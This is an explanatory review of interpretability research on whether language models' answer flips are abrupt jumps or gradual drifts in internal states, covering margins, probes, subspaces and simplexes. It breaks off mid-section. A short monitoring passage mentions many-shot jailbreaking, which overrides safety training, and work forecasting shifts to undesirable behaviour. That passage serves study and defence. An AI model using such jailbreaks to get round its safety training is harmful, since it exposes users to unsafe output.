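# Do language models change their answers by jumps or by gradual shifts in their internal representations?

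## What an answer flip is, and what would make it a jump

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. When people use a model to answer a question, its answer can change if someone rewords the question, adds examples to it, lets the model reason in writing first, or alters the numbers inside the network. An *answer flip* is a change in which of a fixed set of answers, the *options*, the model prefers. The output changes all at once because there is nothing between the letter B and the letter C. The thousands of numbers inside the network that produce the answer may also have jumped from one configuration to another, or they may have shifted gradually until a last small change crossed a boundary, and the printed answer looks the same in both cases.

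### From a question to a letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses very easy questions to study how models handle multiple choice. One prompt contains a statement that corn is yellow, then a question about corn's color and four choices (A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue, D. pink), and ends with "The correct answer is:".

The model first cuts this prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of *layers* (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to that position's vector. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Its value at one token position after one layer is a *state*. In the 28 models that *Geometry of Decision Making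 in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) compares, a state holds between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and its length is the same at every layer within each model.

The state that produces the answer sits at the last position of the prompt, after the colon. When it leaves the final layer, the model rescales it and multiplies it by a large table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

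*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The last step compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the largest.

That last step is discrete whatever happens before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model chooses among only the four letters, and that A has a logit of 5, B has 4.9, and C and D have 1 each. Then A gets a probability of 0.52 and B gets 0.47, so the answer is A. Raising B's logit to 5.1 roughly swaps those two probabilities and changes the answer to B, though neither probability moves by more than about five percentage points.

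Chat services often add randomness when they choose a token. They divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, then draw a token according to the resulting probabilities, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains. Two draws from the same state can therefore produce different letters, so a flip here means a change in the top-scoring option, not a change in the letter drawn.

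*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a decision boundary as the set of inputs on which the top two answers tie. Because the step from the final state to the logits is linear, the ties between any two options form a flat surface in the space of final states, separating states that favor one option from states that favor the other. The answer flips when the state crosses such a surface, regardless of how, or how fast, the state reached it.

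### The margin

The natural way to follow the approach is to measure the distance from a tie. The *margin* of B over A is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the log-odds. In this ratio the sum under the softmax cancels, and what remains is a plain difference of logits:

*m* = log(*p*_B / *p*_A) = *z*_B − *z*_A

The margin is positive when the model gives B a higher probability than A, negative when it gives A the higher probability, and zero when they tie. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of B over A by about 2.72. If A and B are the only options, the probability of B is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*)), an S-shaped function called the sigmoid. If there are other options, the same formula gives B's share of the combined probability of A and B. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) base their whole method on this quantity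 for yes-or-no questions. They add up the probabilities of the different wordings that count as "yes", do the same for "no", and take the log-odds of the two sums.

An answer can flip without a large change inside the model, as differences between computer hardware show. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same problems with three types of graphics processor, always taking the top token. The processors add numbers in different orders, which leads to different rounding errors. In the usual 16-bit number format, this shifted the margin between the two best tokens by a median of 0.063 nats. The typical margin was between 4 and 19 nats, so at most positions such a shift doesn't change the top token. But about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, and a long answer is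 likely to include some of them. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of processors. At the first token that differed, the median margin was 0.125 nats.

The same arithmetic holds for larger disturbances. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies. A small disturbance changes the margin in proportion to the size of the disturbance, and the top token changes when the margin shrinks by more than its original width. Widening the margins should therefore protect against flips. Nagisettygari (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained for a larger gap between the top two tokens, which cut token flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

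Felicio also reports that logits in the 16-bit format can take only certain values, spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart, and that in the median case 1.16% of the model's choices were exact ties. At a fine enough scale, even a margin that changes gradually will move in small steps, so an apparent jump of a tenth of a nat may only reflect the number format.

### Why steady movement can look sudden

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and B's margin over A starts at −6. If each of the next twelve layers adds exactly 1, the margin rises steadily to +6.

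| Margin of B over A | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9975 |

The path is gradual, but the probabilities in the bottom row appear to jump. Over the first third of the path, the probability of B rises by less than 0.12. It then climbs steeply, going from 0.1 to 0.9 between margins of about −2.2 and +2.2, which is 4.4 of the 12 units, or 37% of the path. The layer that raises the margin from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the probability, nearly three times the 0.083 it would add if the increase were spread evenly over twelve layers. Someone who plotted only the probability might well report that the model "decides" around the sixth or seventh layer.

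The shape of the sigmoid causes this. Its slope equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so the same small change in the margin affects the probability a hundred times more at a tie. The distortion also grows with the range the margin covers. Moving the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 always takes a change of 4.4 nats. If the margin ran from −30 to +30, that would be only 7% of the range, and the curve would look like a sudden jump.

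Probability can also hide a jump. A margin that jumps from 6 to 12 in a single layer raises the probability by only 0.0025, too little to see on a plot of probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, which seems the only safe practice, because they find that each scale shows things the other hides.

The margin is also limited because it reduces a state of thousands of numbers to one. The state can change greatly in directions parallel to the boundary without changing the margin. A margin between letters can miss a choice that exists in another form. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a model's states, on two models answering four-option questions. Right after the last option in the prompt, the probes could already identify which option in the list the model had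 chosen. That option's letter became readable only near the point of output, so tracking the letters alone would date the choice too late.

### Three options and the triangle

With three options, the probabilities add up to one, and a single point in a triangle can show all three. Each corner, or *vertex*, represents certainty in one option. A point on an edge splits all the probability between two options, and the centre represents a probability of one third for each. The triangle is an example of a *simplex*. For two options the simplex is a line segment, and for four it is a tetrahedron. The same construction works for any number of options. *Discrete Flow Maps* (2026), for example, describes language modelling on a simplex with one vertex for every token in the vocabulary.

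Three lines, along which the top two options are tied, run from the centre of the triangle to the middles of its edges. They divide the triangle into three regions, one for each preferred option. A flip is a step across one of these lines.

The triangle shows something that the margin between A and B leaves out. Let A's logit fall steadily from 3 to −3 while B's rises from −3 to 3, so that the margin again goes from −6 to +6. If C's logit stays at 0, all three options tie halfway and the path runs through the centre of the triangle. If C's logit stays at −4, C has less than 1% at the halfway point and the path hugs the edge between A and B. The margin between A and B is identical in the two cases, although in the first the model passes through complete indecision and in the second it only ever weighs two answers. (This triangle is a picture of output probabilities. Whether the states themselves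 lie in such a shape is an empirical matter.)

### Jump, drift, or steep crossing

A change from A to B could then take one of three forms.

The flip could be a *jump* between vertices. The state stays near the A vertex, then moves close to the B vertex in one step, with no states in between. That step accounts for far more of the total movement than it would if the movement were spread evenly across all steps. In the twelve-layer example, the margin would stay near −6 up to some layer and near +6 from the next layer on.

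It could be a *drift*, in which the movement is spread over many steps and passes through intermediate states with margins of −2, 0 and 1. The purest drift moves at constant speed.

The flip could also be a steep but continuous crossing, where nearly all of the movement falls within a short stretch but finer steps would still reach the states in between. Suppose an experimenter increases the strength of an intervention in steps of 0.5 and sees the margin go from −5 to +5 in one step. This looks like a jump, but steps of 0.01 might show the margin passing through values in between. Even the constant-speed path looks like a jump to someone who measures only its two ends.

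Whether a flip counts as a jump therefore depends on the size of the step, and some steps, such as the one from one layer to the next, can't be divided. When the steps can be divided, a small enough change to an inner state must produce a small change in the margin, rounding aside, because every operation between that state and the logits is continuous in an ordinary transformer, the standard design of language models. The open question is then how steeply the margin changes where the answer flips. Models that send each token to one of several sub-networks are an exception, because a small change to the state can switch the routing.

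Gradual shifts and jumps can also occur together. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) treats the state at the end of each sentence of reasoning as a point that moves continuously with some noise, but adds hidden regimes that the process switches between abruptly.

### Four ways to measure the change

In most of the examples so far, a "step" has meant a layer. Researchers track the change along four axes, and a result on one does not apply to the others.

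To study change along the *layers*, researchers keep the prompt fixed and follow the state at the last position up through the network. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, did this with 2,256 factual questions and computed a *centroid* for each answer, the average state of all questions that received that answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions whose state was nearest the centroid of their own answer rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The states kept clustering more tightly around their centroids for about ten more layers, so the same process shows a jump in which centroid is nearest and a longer convergence in how tightly the states cluster.

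Researchers can vary the *strength of an intervention* while keeping the prompt and layer fixed. In *steering*, they add a growing multiple of some vector to the model's internal state. *CBMAS* (2026) reports that supportive words overtake others in the ranking near strength zero, while the underlying difference in logits changes continuously.

A third axis is the *amount of context*. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath. The probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off. In the formula used to predict this curve, the log-odds of a matching answer grow smoothly with the number of examples. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. This real model's behavior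 is close to the constant-speed example, though the formula describes averages over many prompts, and the change may be less smooth on single prompts.

The last axis is the *tokens of written reasoning*, the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted this text after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. In one of their illustrations, the answer changes from C to B, right back to C, and later to D, where it stays. Such brief reversals occurred about three times per reasoning trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so a flip is not a reliable sign that the model has decided. A stricter criterion is *commitment*, the point after which the preferred option no longer changes and its margin stays above a set threshold.

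### Monitoring and prediction

If a model's preferences drift, someone watching its internal states could see a change coming before it shows in the output. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model that reasons about its next move in a small grid world. When they forced a move at intermediate points in the reasoning, the average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They call this rise gradual, but an average over 1,276 decisions can rise smoothly even if the preference in each decision jumps, because the jumps can happen at different points. Early warning is possible in either case. In 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its text, the preference had almost always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

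A monitor's readings can also be misleading. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. That rise could reflect a decision, but it could equally reflect the word the model was about to write.

Predicting a change in behaviour requires a quantity that changes first. Bigelow and colleagues used their formula to estimate how many examples it takes for a persona to win out, and the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the observed crossing points. This is directly relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of harmful examples in the prompt overrides a model's safety training. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) uses a similar quantity in a simplified model. Its sign determines which of two kinds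 of output wins out, and the "tipping wall" is where it equals zero. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, tested a forecast of this type on seven models. They compared the state of a conversation with the average states of desirable and undesirable phrases, and their formula correctly classified the shift to undesirable output as immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. The test was small, with only three prompts and no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

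## How the directions that separate the options are found

The margin describes a preference only at the output. To follow a preference inside the model, researchers look for the *option subspace*, the few directions that separate states leading to different options. Projecting a state onto these directions reduces thousands of numbers to a few coordinates, which researchers can track from one step to the next to see whether they jump or shift gradually. There are several methods for finding these directions, and they don't always find the same ones.

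### Class means, and why K options need at most K − 1 directions

The simplest method uses labelled states. A researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the state at the last position after a chosen layer, and labels each state with the answer the model gave. If μ_A and μ_B are the average states for the two answers, the *difference of class means* is

*d* = μ_B − μ_A

and the position of a state *h* along it is the dot product *h* · *d*, divided by the length of *d*.

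In an invented example, each state has only two numbers. Four states lead to A: (−3, −3), (3, 3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Four lead to B: (1, −3), (7, 3), (5, −1) and (3, 1). The averages are (0, 0) and (4, 0), so *d* = (4, 0) and only the first number matters. A cut at 2, halfway between the averages, puts six states on the correct side and misplaces the A state (3, 3) and the B state (1, −3).

With K options there are K averages. Subtracting the mean of these averages from each one gives the centred averages *c*₁, …, *c*_K. These add up to zero, so any one of them equals minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. In the example they are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), which lie on one line. Three options give at most a plane, and four give at most a three-dimensional space. This limit holds for any labels, even random ones, so the fact that four answer averages fit into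 three dimensions is not evidence about the model.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) can test whether the averages need fewer directions, which would be a discovery. The researcher stacks the centred averages as rows of a matrix *C* and factors it as *C* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, the singular value decomposition. The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions, and the numbers in Σ measure how far the averages spread along each. If one number is much larger than the rest, the averages lie nearly on a line.

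Researchers more often apply PCA to all the individual states, which finds the directions of greatest variation, whatever its cause. In the example, the first direction is about (0.85, 0.53). It tilts toward the diagonal along which both groups scatter, and using it misplaces the same two states. Wong and colleagues found that PCA plots separated correct from incorrect options mainly in the middle layers, although trained classifiers could still distinguish them in the last layers.

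### Linear discriminant analysis and trained probes

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) takes the scatter within each group into account. It looks for the direction *w* that maximises

*J*(*w*) = (*w*ᵀ*S*_B*w*) / (*w*ᵀ*S*_W*w*)

where *S*_B measures how the class averages vary and *S*_W how states vary around their own average. For two options the solution is proportional to *S*_W⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A). In the example, *S*_W has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, and the solution is proportional to (5, −4).

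| | Position along the difference of means | Position along the LDA direction |
|---|---|---|
| States leading to A | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −9, −3, 3, 9 |
| States leading to B | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 11, 17, 23, 29 |

A cut at 10 now separates all eight states. The second number has the same average in both groups, so it's useless for predicting the answer on its own. LDA uses it because it rises and falls with the noise in the first number, and subtracting it cancels that noise. The best direction for reading the answer therefore differs from the direction that leads from the average A state to the average B state, and anyone who plots a path along one of them needs to know which one it is.

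Because *S*_B comes from the centred averages, LDA also gives at most K − 1 directions. It needs a reliable estimate of *S*_W, which is hard to get when each state holds thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred examples.

A *linear probe* gives each option *k* a score, *w*_k · *h* + *b*_k, without estimating *S*_W. Here *w*_k is a weight vector and *b*_k is an offset. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights and offsets to fit the labels. The probe's log-odds of B over A are (*w*_B − *w*_A) · *h* + (*b*_B − *b*_A), which has the same form as the model's margin, so researchers can use them to estimate the margin at layers long before the output. Adding the same vector to every *w*_k leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only K − 1 directions matter here too.

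### The model's own output vectors

The unembedding matrix already contains a direction for every pair of options. If *u*_A and *u*_B are its rows for the two letters, and *g* is the rescaling before the output, the margin at the last layer is exactly

*m* = (*u*_B − *u*_A) · *g*(*h*)

This requires no labels or training. Researchers often apply the same formula to earlier layers, a technique called the *logit lens*, but it can miss a preference that the model represents there in some other form. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained probes to predict a model's own answer and compared the probes' directions with the output vectors of the answer symbols. At the intermediate layers they studied, the two subspaces were 65° to 70° apart on average, where 90° would mean no overlap. So a probe can detect an answer even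 when the output vectors show little of it.

### Learned rotations and swapped states

All of these methods find directions that correlate with the answer or, at the last layer, compute it. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for directions that control the answer. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's state with the matching part of the source's:

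*h*′ = *h*_base + *R*ᵀ*R*(*h*_source − *h*_base)

The rows of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the candidate subspace. The computation rotates both states, swaps a few coordinates, and rotates them back. If the subspace encodes which option the model chooses, the model should then give the source's answer. Training adjusts *R* by gradient descent to make this happen as often as possible. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

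A tiny network from the paper shows why the rotation matters. It answers "true" only when both of its inputs are true, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20° to get two hidden numbers, adds them, and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden numbers of −0.34 and 0.94, and the inputs (1, 1) give 0.60 and 1.28. To change the first input from false to true, one could try copying the first hidden number from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The sum is then only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate instead, and rotating again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The network holds its first input separately, but in a direction that doesn't match either hidden number.

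Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on both of their main tasks, but in one of them, judging whether one word entails another, the subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. A perfect swap score therefore shows that a subspace contains everything needed for the choice, though the choice itself might still happen later.

The basic method also requires the researcher to set the number of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that manual search with a mask learned during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that uses any learnable, invertible transformation and sets aside part of the state that should have no effect on behaviour. Every version starts from a guess about what the model computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All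 at Once* (2025) therefore classes the method among those that first propose an algorithm and then search for it.

### The Chinchilla study and its successors

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied several of these ideas to multiple choice. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, gets from the text of the right answer to its letter. Smaller models in the same family failed at this step. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when answering by letter, about the same as guessing.

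The study focused on *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. A head computes a vector called a *query* at the current position and one called a *key* at each earlier position, and it copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query. In Chinchilla, 32 heads and 13 other components accounted for 80% of the direct effect favoring the correct letter. At the last position, some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, copy the letter from the correct answer's label to the output.

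Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries and keys of these heads on 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and kept only the three strongest directions from a singular value decomposition. These directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation. The keys fell into four tight clusters, one per label, and four cluster averages always fit in three dimensions. The informative result is that the heads worked as well with these three directions as with the full vectors.

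The compressed subspace carried over only partly to other labels. It still worked with different separators between the options, but with random capital letters in place of A to D it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The directions seem to encode "the second item in a list" in part, and the letter B in part. (Numbered options were no test, because Chinchilla itself handled them badly.)

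Later work moved to open models. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) used a well-chosen head to read out the answer, taking the option whose key best matched the query. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three model families on three datasets and again found a sparse set of heads that promote the answer letter. These heads, like Chinchilla's correct letter heads, act at the last position. Wong and colleagues also looked at earlier positions and found information there that the model did not seem to use directly.

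### Readable information and used information

As the previous section described, a probe can detect which option in the list a model has chosen as soon as the last option ends. Wong and colleagues tested whether this signal controls the answer. They took two prompts with different correct answers and, in one run, replaced only the part of the state in the probe's subspace with the corresponding part from the other run. The swap had a large effect on the logits of the answer letters at the final token before the letter, but almost none right after the last option, so the directions that the probe read at that earlier position did not determine the letter.

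That doesn't prove that the early signal is unused, because the model may use it through other directions or may already have copied it elsewhere. Wong and colleagues also warn that probe accuracy can reflect mere correlates.

Park and colleagues found the same gap within a single position. They trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the answer the model gave. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 56.7% of the time, while the first probe recovered the correct answer from the model's internal states 76.3% of the time. The two probes' subspaces were 60° to 80° apart in the middle layers and almost 90° apart in the late ones, about the same as random subspaces.

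A subspace fitted to correct answers is not an option subspace, because the model may choose a different answer. Park and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the second probe's directions. They shifted each state within that probe's subspace until its coordinates matched those of the correct-answer probe, changing the rest of the state as little as possible. Doing this at six layers raised accuracy to 73.5%, so the model uses these directions or ones close to them. It is less clear how general the directions are. Subspaces fitted on one dataset often had little or no effect on another, although some transferred between similar tasks even when the answer symbols and the number of options differed.

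### Counting dimensions without labels

Other studies estimate how many dimensions the states occupy. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. For example, a curve has an intrinsic dimension of one even if it bends through three-dimensional space.

The *TwoNN* estimator needs only two distances per point. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances from a state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, let μ = *r*₂/*r*₁. When points spread evenly over a *d*-dimensional surface, at least locally, the number of neighbours within a distance *r* grows as *r*^*d*. From this it follows that

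*P*(μ > *x*) = *x*^(−*d*), so *d* = −log(1 − *F*(μ)) / log μ

where *F*(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is no larger than μ. Half of all ratios exceed 2^(1/*d*), which is 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.02 in 37. At higher dimensions, then, the estimate depends on tiny differences between distances, and noise can easily distort it.

Two related estimators use more neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimator takes the *k* nearest, at distances *T*₁ to *T*_k, and computes

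*d* = [ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σⱼ log(*T*_k/*T*ⱼ) ]⁻¹

around each point before averaging. *GRIDE* works like TwoNN but compares neighbours further out, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

Joshi and colleagues applied all three methods to their 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they estimated the dimension of the state and of the update that the layer's last sub-network adds to it. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, far below the number of values in a state. The dimension of the updates rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. In most models, the peak was close to the layer where the logit lens began to give correct answers. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy always rose most steeply after the peak.

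The dimension of the states themselves changed more smoothly. This matters for whether answers jump or shift gradually, because the state is the running sum of the layers' updates, and a sharp peak in the updates is compatible with a gradual change in the state.

Joshi and colleagues call the link between dimension and decision correlational, and their results contain exceptions. The rise and fall in dimension appeared only where a model did clearly better than the baseline. In Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise after a low point in dimension rather than a peak. Across models, lower dimension at the last layer correlated with higher accuracy, but this correlation disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

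Intrinsic dimension also differs from the dimension of the option subspace. Separating four options takes at most three directions, while the estimates of 5 to 37 include every other way the questions differ, such as topic and length. A curved surface of low intrinsic dimension can also extend through many straight directions. In Llama-2-7B, it took 456 principal components to capture 95% of the variance in states at the end of prompts from eight tasks.

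### DecodeShare: a subspace shared across tasks

That last figure comes from Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, who looked for directions that a model uses across many tasks. Their method depends on a distinction in how models run. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called *prefill*, and stores intermediate results. It then *decodes*, processing one new token at a time and reusing what it stored. Most methods estimate directions from prefill states. DecodeShare estimates them from decoding states, in three steps:

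1. Run the model on 128 prompts from each task, save the states during decoding, and subtract each task's average.
2. Pool the tasks and keep the principal components that together hold 95% of the variance.
3. Call a component *shared* if it accounts for at least 0.1% of the variance in each of a minimum number of tasks.

At layer 10 of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this left 73 to 124 shared directions, or 2.0% to 2.7% of the layer's width. Randomised versions of the data never produced nearly as many. However, the percentage depends heavily on the selection rule, including the cutoff and the number of tasks on which a direction must pass it. For Llama-2-7B, a cutoff of 0.1% gives 109 directions, 0.01% gives 2,353 and 1% gives one. In a larger set of 13 tasks, no direction in that model passed the cutoff on every task, and 35 passed it on at least eight.

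The removal experiment is more informative. During decoding, Shao and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the state,

*h*′ = *h* − α*QQ*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *Q* are the shared directions and α sets the strength. Then they scored each candidate answer by its probability, so that badly formatted text could not count as a wrong answer. The shared directions carry an unusually large part of the state, and removing that much of anything might do harm. One control therefore removed the same number of other directions, scaled up to cause an equally large change. A second control removed 1,843 other directions, enough to match the size of the change without scaling. These are the results for Llama-2-7B at full strength:

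| Task | Unchanged | Shared removed | Same number of others, scaled | 1,843 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4% | 27.0% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% |
| StrategyQA | 55.5% | 54.9% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

On the first three tasks, removing the shared directions lowered accuracy to near chance, while the controls lowered it far less. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the controls lowered accuracy more. When Shao and colleagues estimated the subspace without using the task being tested, the drop was smaller. Averaged over eight tasks, accuracy fell from about 40% to 34%, while a random control left it at 40%. The effect also appeared in models with 3, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

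On 42 mathematics questions whose answers all flipped at full strength, the margin fell by an average of 0.32 at half strength, 1.48 at three-quarters and 3.70 at full strength. The average margin passed through intermediate values, although it fell faster at higher strengths.

The paper also argues that directions estimated from the prompt fail to reproduce this effect. The two subspaces do lie far apart, at an average angle of 80° in Llama-2-7B. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, however, because two of the paper's experiments disagree:

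| Task | First experiment: unchanged | Decoding directions removed | Prompt directions removed | Second experiment: unchanged | Decoding directions removed | Prompt directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 53.3% | 23.1% | 54.3% | 55.6% | 23.8% | 20.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 26.5% | 50.9% | 53.1% | 27.9% | 23.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 26.8% | 27.8% |
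| QASC | 48.9% | 13.7% | 50.3% | 52.6% | 18.5% | 20.7% |

In the first experiment, which used 48 directions, removing the prompt directions had no effect. In the second, which used 126, it did about as much damage as removing the decoding directions. The number of directions doesn't explain the conflict, because a run with only 16 also showed similar damage from both on these four tasks. The difference between the two kinds of directions is clearer when the model writes out its answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, removing the decoding directions cut accuracy from 19.6% to 0.3%, while removing the prompt directions left it at 19.1%. For choices among fixed options, it remains unsettled whether removing the prompt directions has an effect.

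### Does a shared subspace separate the options?

A subspace that a model needs for many tasks could represent the model's choice, or it could represent something the model needs in order to choose, such as the format or the current step. Removing the subspace would lower accuracy and change answers in both cases.

DecodeShare finds its directions without using the answers, and it finds many more than the K − 1 that would be enough to separate K options. Shao and colleagues divided a 32-dimensional version of the shared subspace into a three-dimensional part tied to the output and a 29-dimensional remainder. Removing the three dimensions raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing the other 29 lowered it by 16.8 points. Probes could use the larger part to detect digits, equation symbols and words that mark steps of reasoning, none of which is a choice between answer options.

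The most direct evidence comes from putting the removed component back. When Shao and colleagues restored each question's own component throughout decoding, every flipped multiple-choice answer returned to what it had been. This was guaranteed, because adding back exactly what they had subtracted recreates the original state. But when they used the component from a different question at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, it still rescued 79% of the flipped answers on a set of mathematics questions, compared with 75% for the question's own component in the same test. This suggests that the component doesn't carry the choice of a letter. If it did, a component from another question should often have brought the wrong letter with it.

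So at this depth the shared subspace overlaps little with the option subspace. The two may overlap more in deeper layers. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the question's own component rescued every flipped answer, while a component from another question rescued only 25%. This would be expected if, by that layer, the shared directions held information specific to the question, possibly the answer itself.

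### What a candidate subspace has to pass

Good separation on the data used to find the directions is weak evidence that they will work on new data. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a random two-way labelling of fewer than about 2*d* points. For states of 4,096 numbers, that means up to about 8,000 examples with meaningless labels. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applied LDA to vectors that represent mathematics questions and measured how tightly questions of the same subject cluster, on a scale where 1 is best. LDA raised the score from 0.02 to 0.94, but the same 5,000 questions were used for both fitting and scoring, so the result doesn't show how well the directions would work on new questions. A proper test uses *held-out data*. It must also keep all options of one question on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Wong and colleagues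 did when they trained probes for single options. Otherwise, the test contains near-copies of the training examples.

Researchers use *shuffled labels* to measure how much separation the method produces when the labels are meaningless. They reassign the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure. *StateSwap* (2026) did this for states from two framings of multiple-choice questions, one about supporting options and one about eliminating them. Separation peaked in the middle layers with the true labels but stayed low at every layer with ten random reassignments.

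A subspace can pass both checks and still depend on the form of the question. New wordings and new answer symbols test for this. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters without retraining their probe, then right after the last option it largely failed to predict the letter but could still predict the position in the list. Without that test, a representation of position would have been mistaken for one of the letter. A subspace can also mix the format of the reply with the choice. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) had models judge the same candidate answers in five formats, such as yes or no, true or false, and A or B. When the prompt announced the format first, a classifier could detect it from the state at the end of the candidate answer, before the model had begun to reply. The study finds the directions in which the formats differ and measures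 how much of a yes-or-no direction lies along them.

The last requirement is a *causal test*. Removing the subspace should damage the choice more than removing an equally large part of the state elsewhere. Swapping the subspace between two questions should also carry over the source question's answer. This second condition is harder to meet, and it distinguishes an option subspace from other things the model needs. Both tests need controls in the same model and at the same layer, because the baseline varies widely. After Shao and colleagues flipped 548 answers at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, a repair with random subspaces of the same size restored half of them. At the same layer of Falcon-7B, it restored one of 97 flipped answers.

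## Whether the options sit at the corners of a simplex

A subspace can separate a question's options without showing what lies between them. The states for three options might form three tight clumps with empty space between, or they might fill a triangle, where a state halfway between the A and B corners corresponds to the model giving each of those letters about half the probability. A model that changes its answer gradually has to pass through such intermediate states, so it matters whether they exist and what they represent.

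The corners alone are no evidence, because the centroids of three or four answers will almost always form a triangle or a tetrahedron. What counts is where the individual states fall. Every point in a simplex with corners *v*₁, …, *v*_K is a weighted average of those corners,

*h* = *b*₁*v*₁ + … + *b*_K*v*_K

where the weights are never negative and add up to one. These weights are the point's *barycentric coordinates*. A point at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) lies near the first corner. If a model's states formed a simplex of options, their coordinates should follow the probabilities it gives to those options.

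### Mess3, a process with three hidden states

The clearest simplexes come from small transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves among a fixed set of hidden states and emits a token with each move. We call these hidden states *modes* to distinguish them from a language model's own states. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best possible predictor keeps a probability for each mode and updates these probabilities after every token. A *belief state* here is just this list of probabilities.

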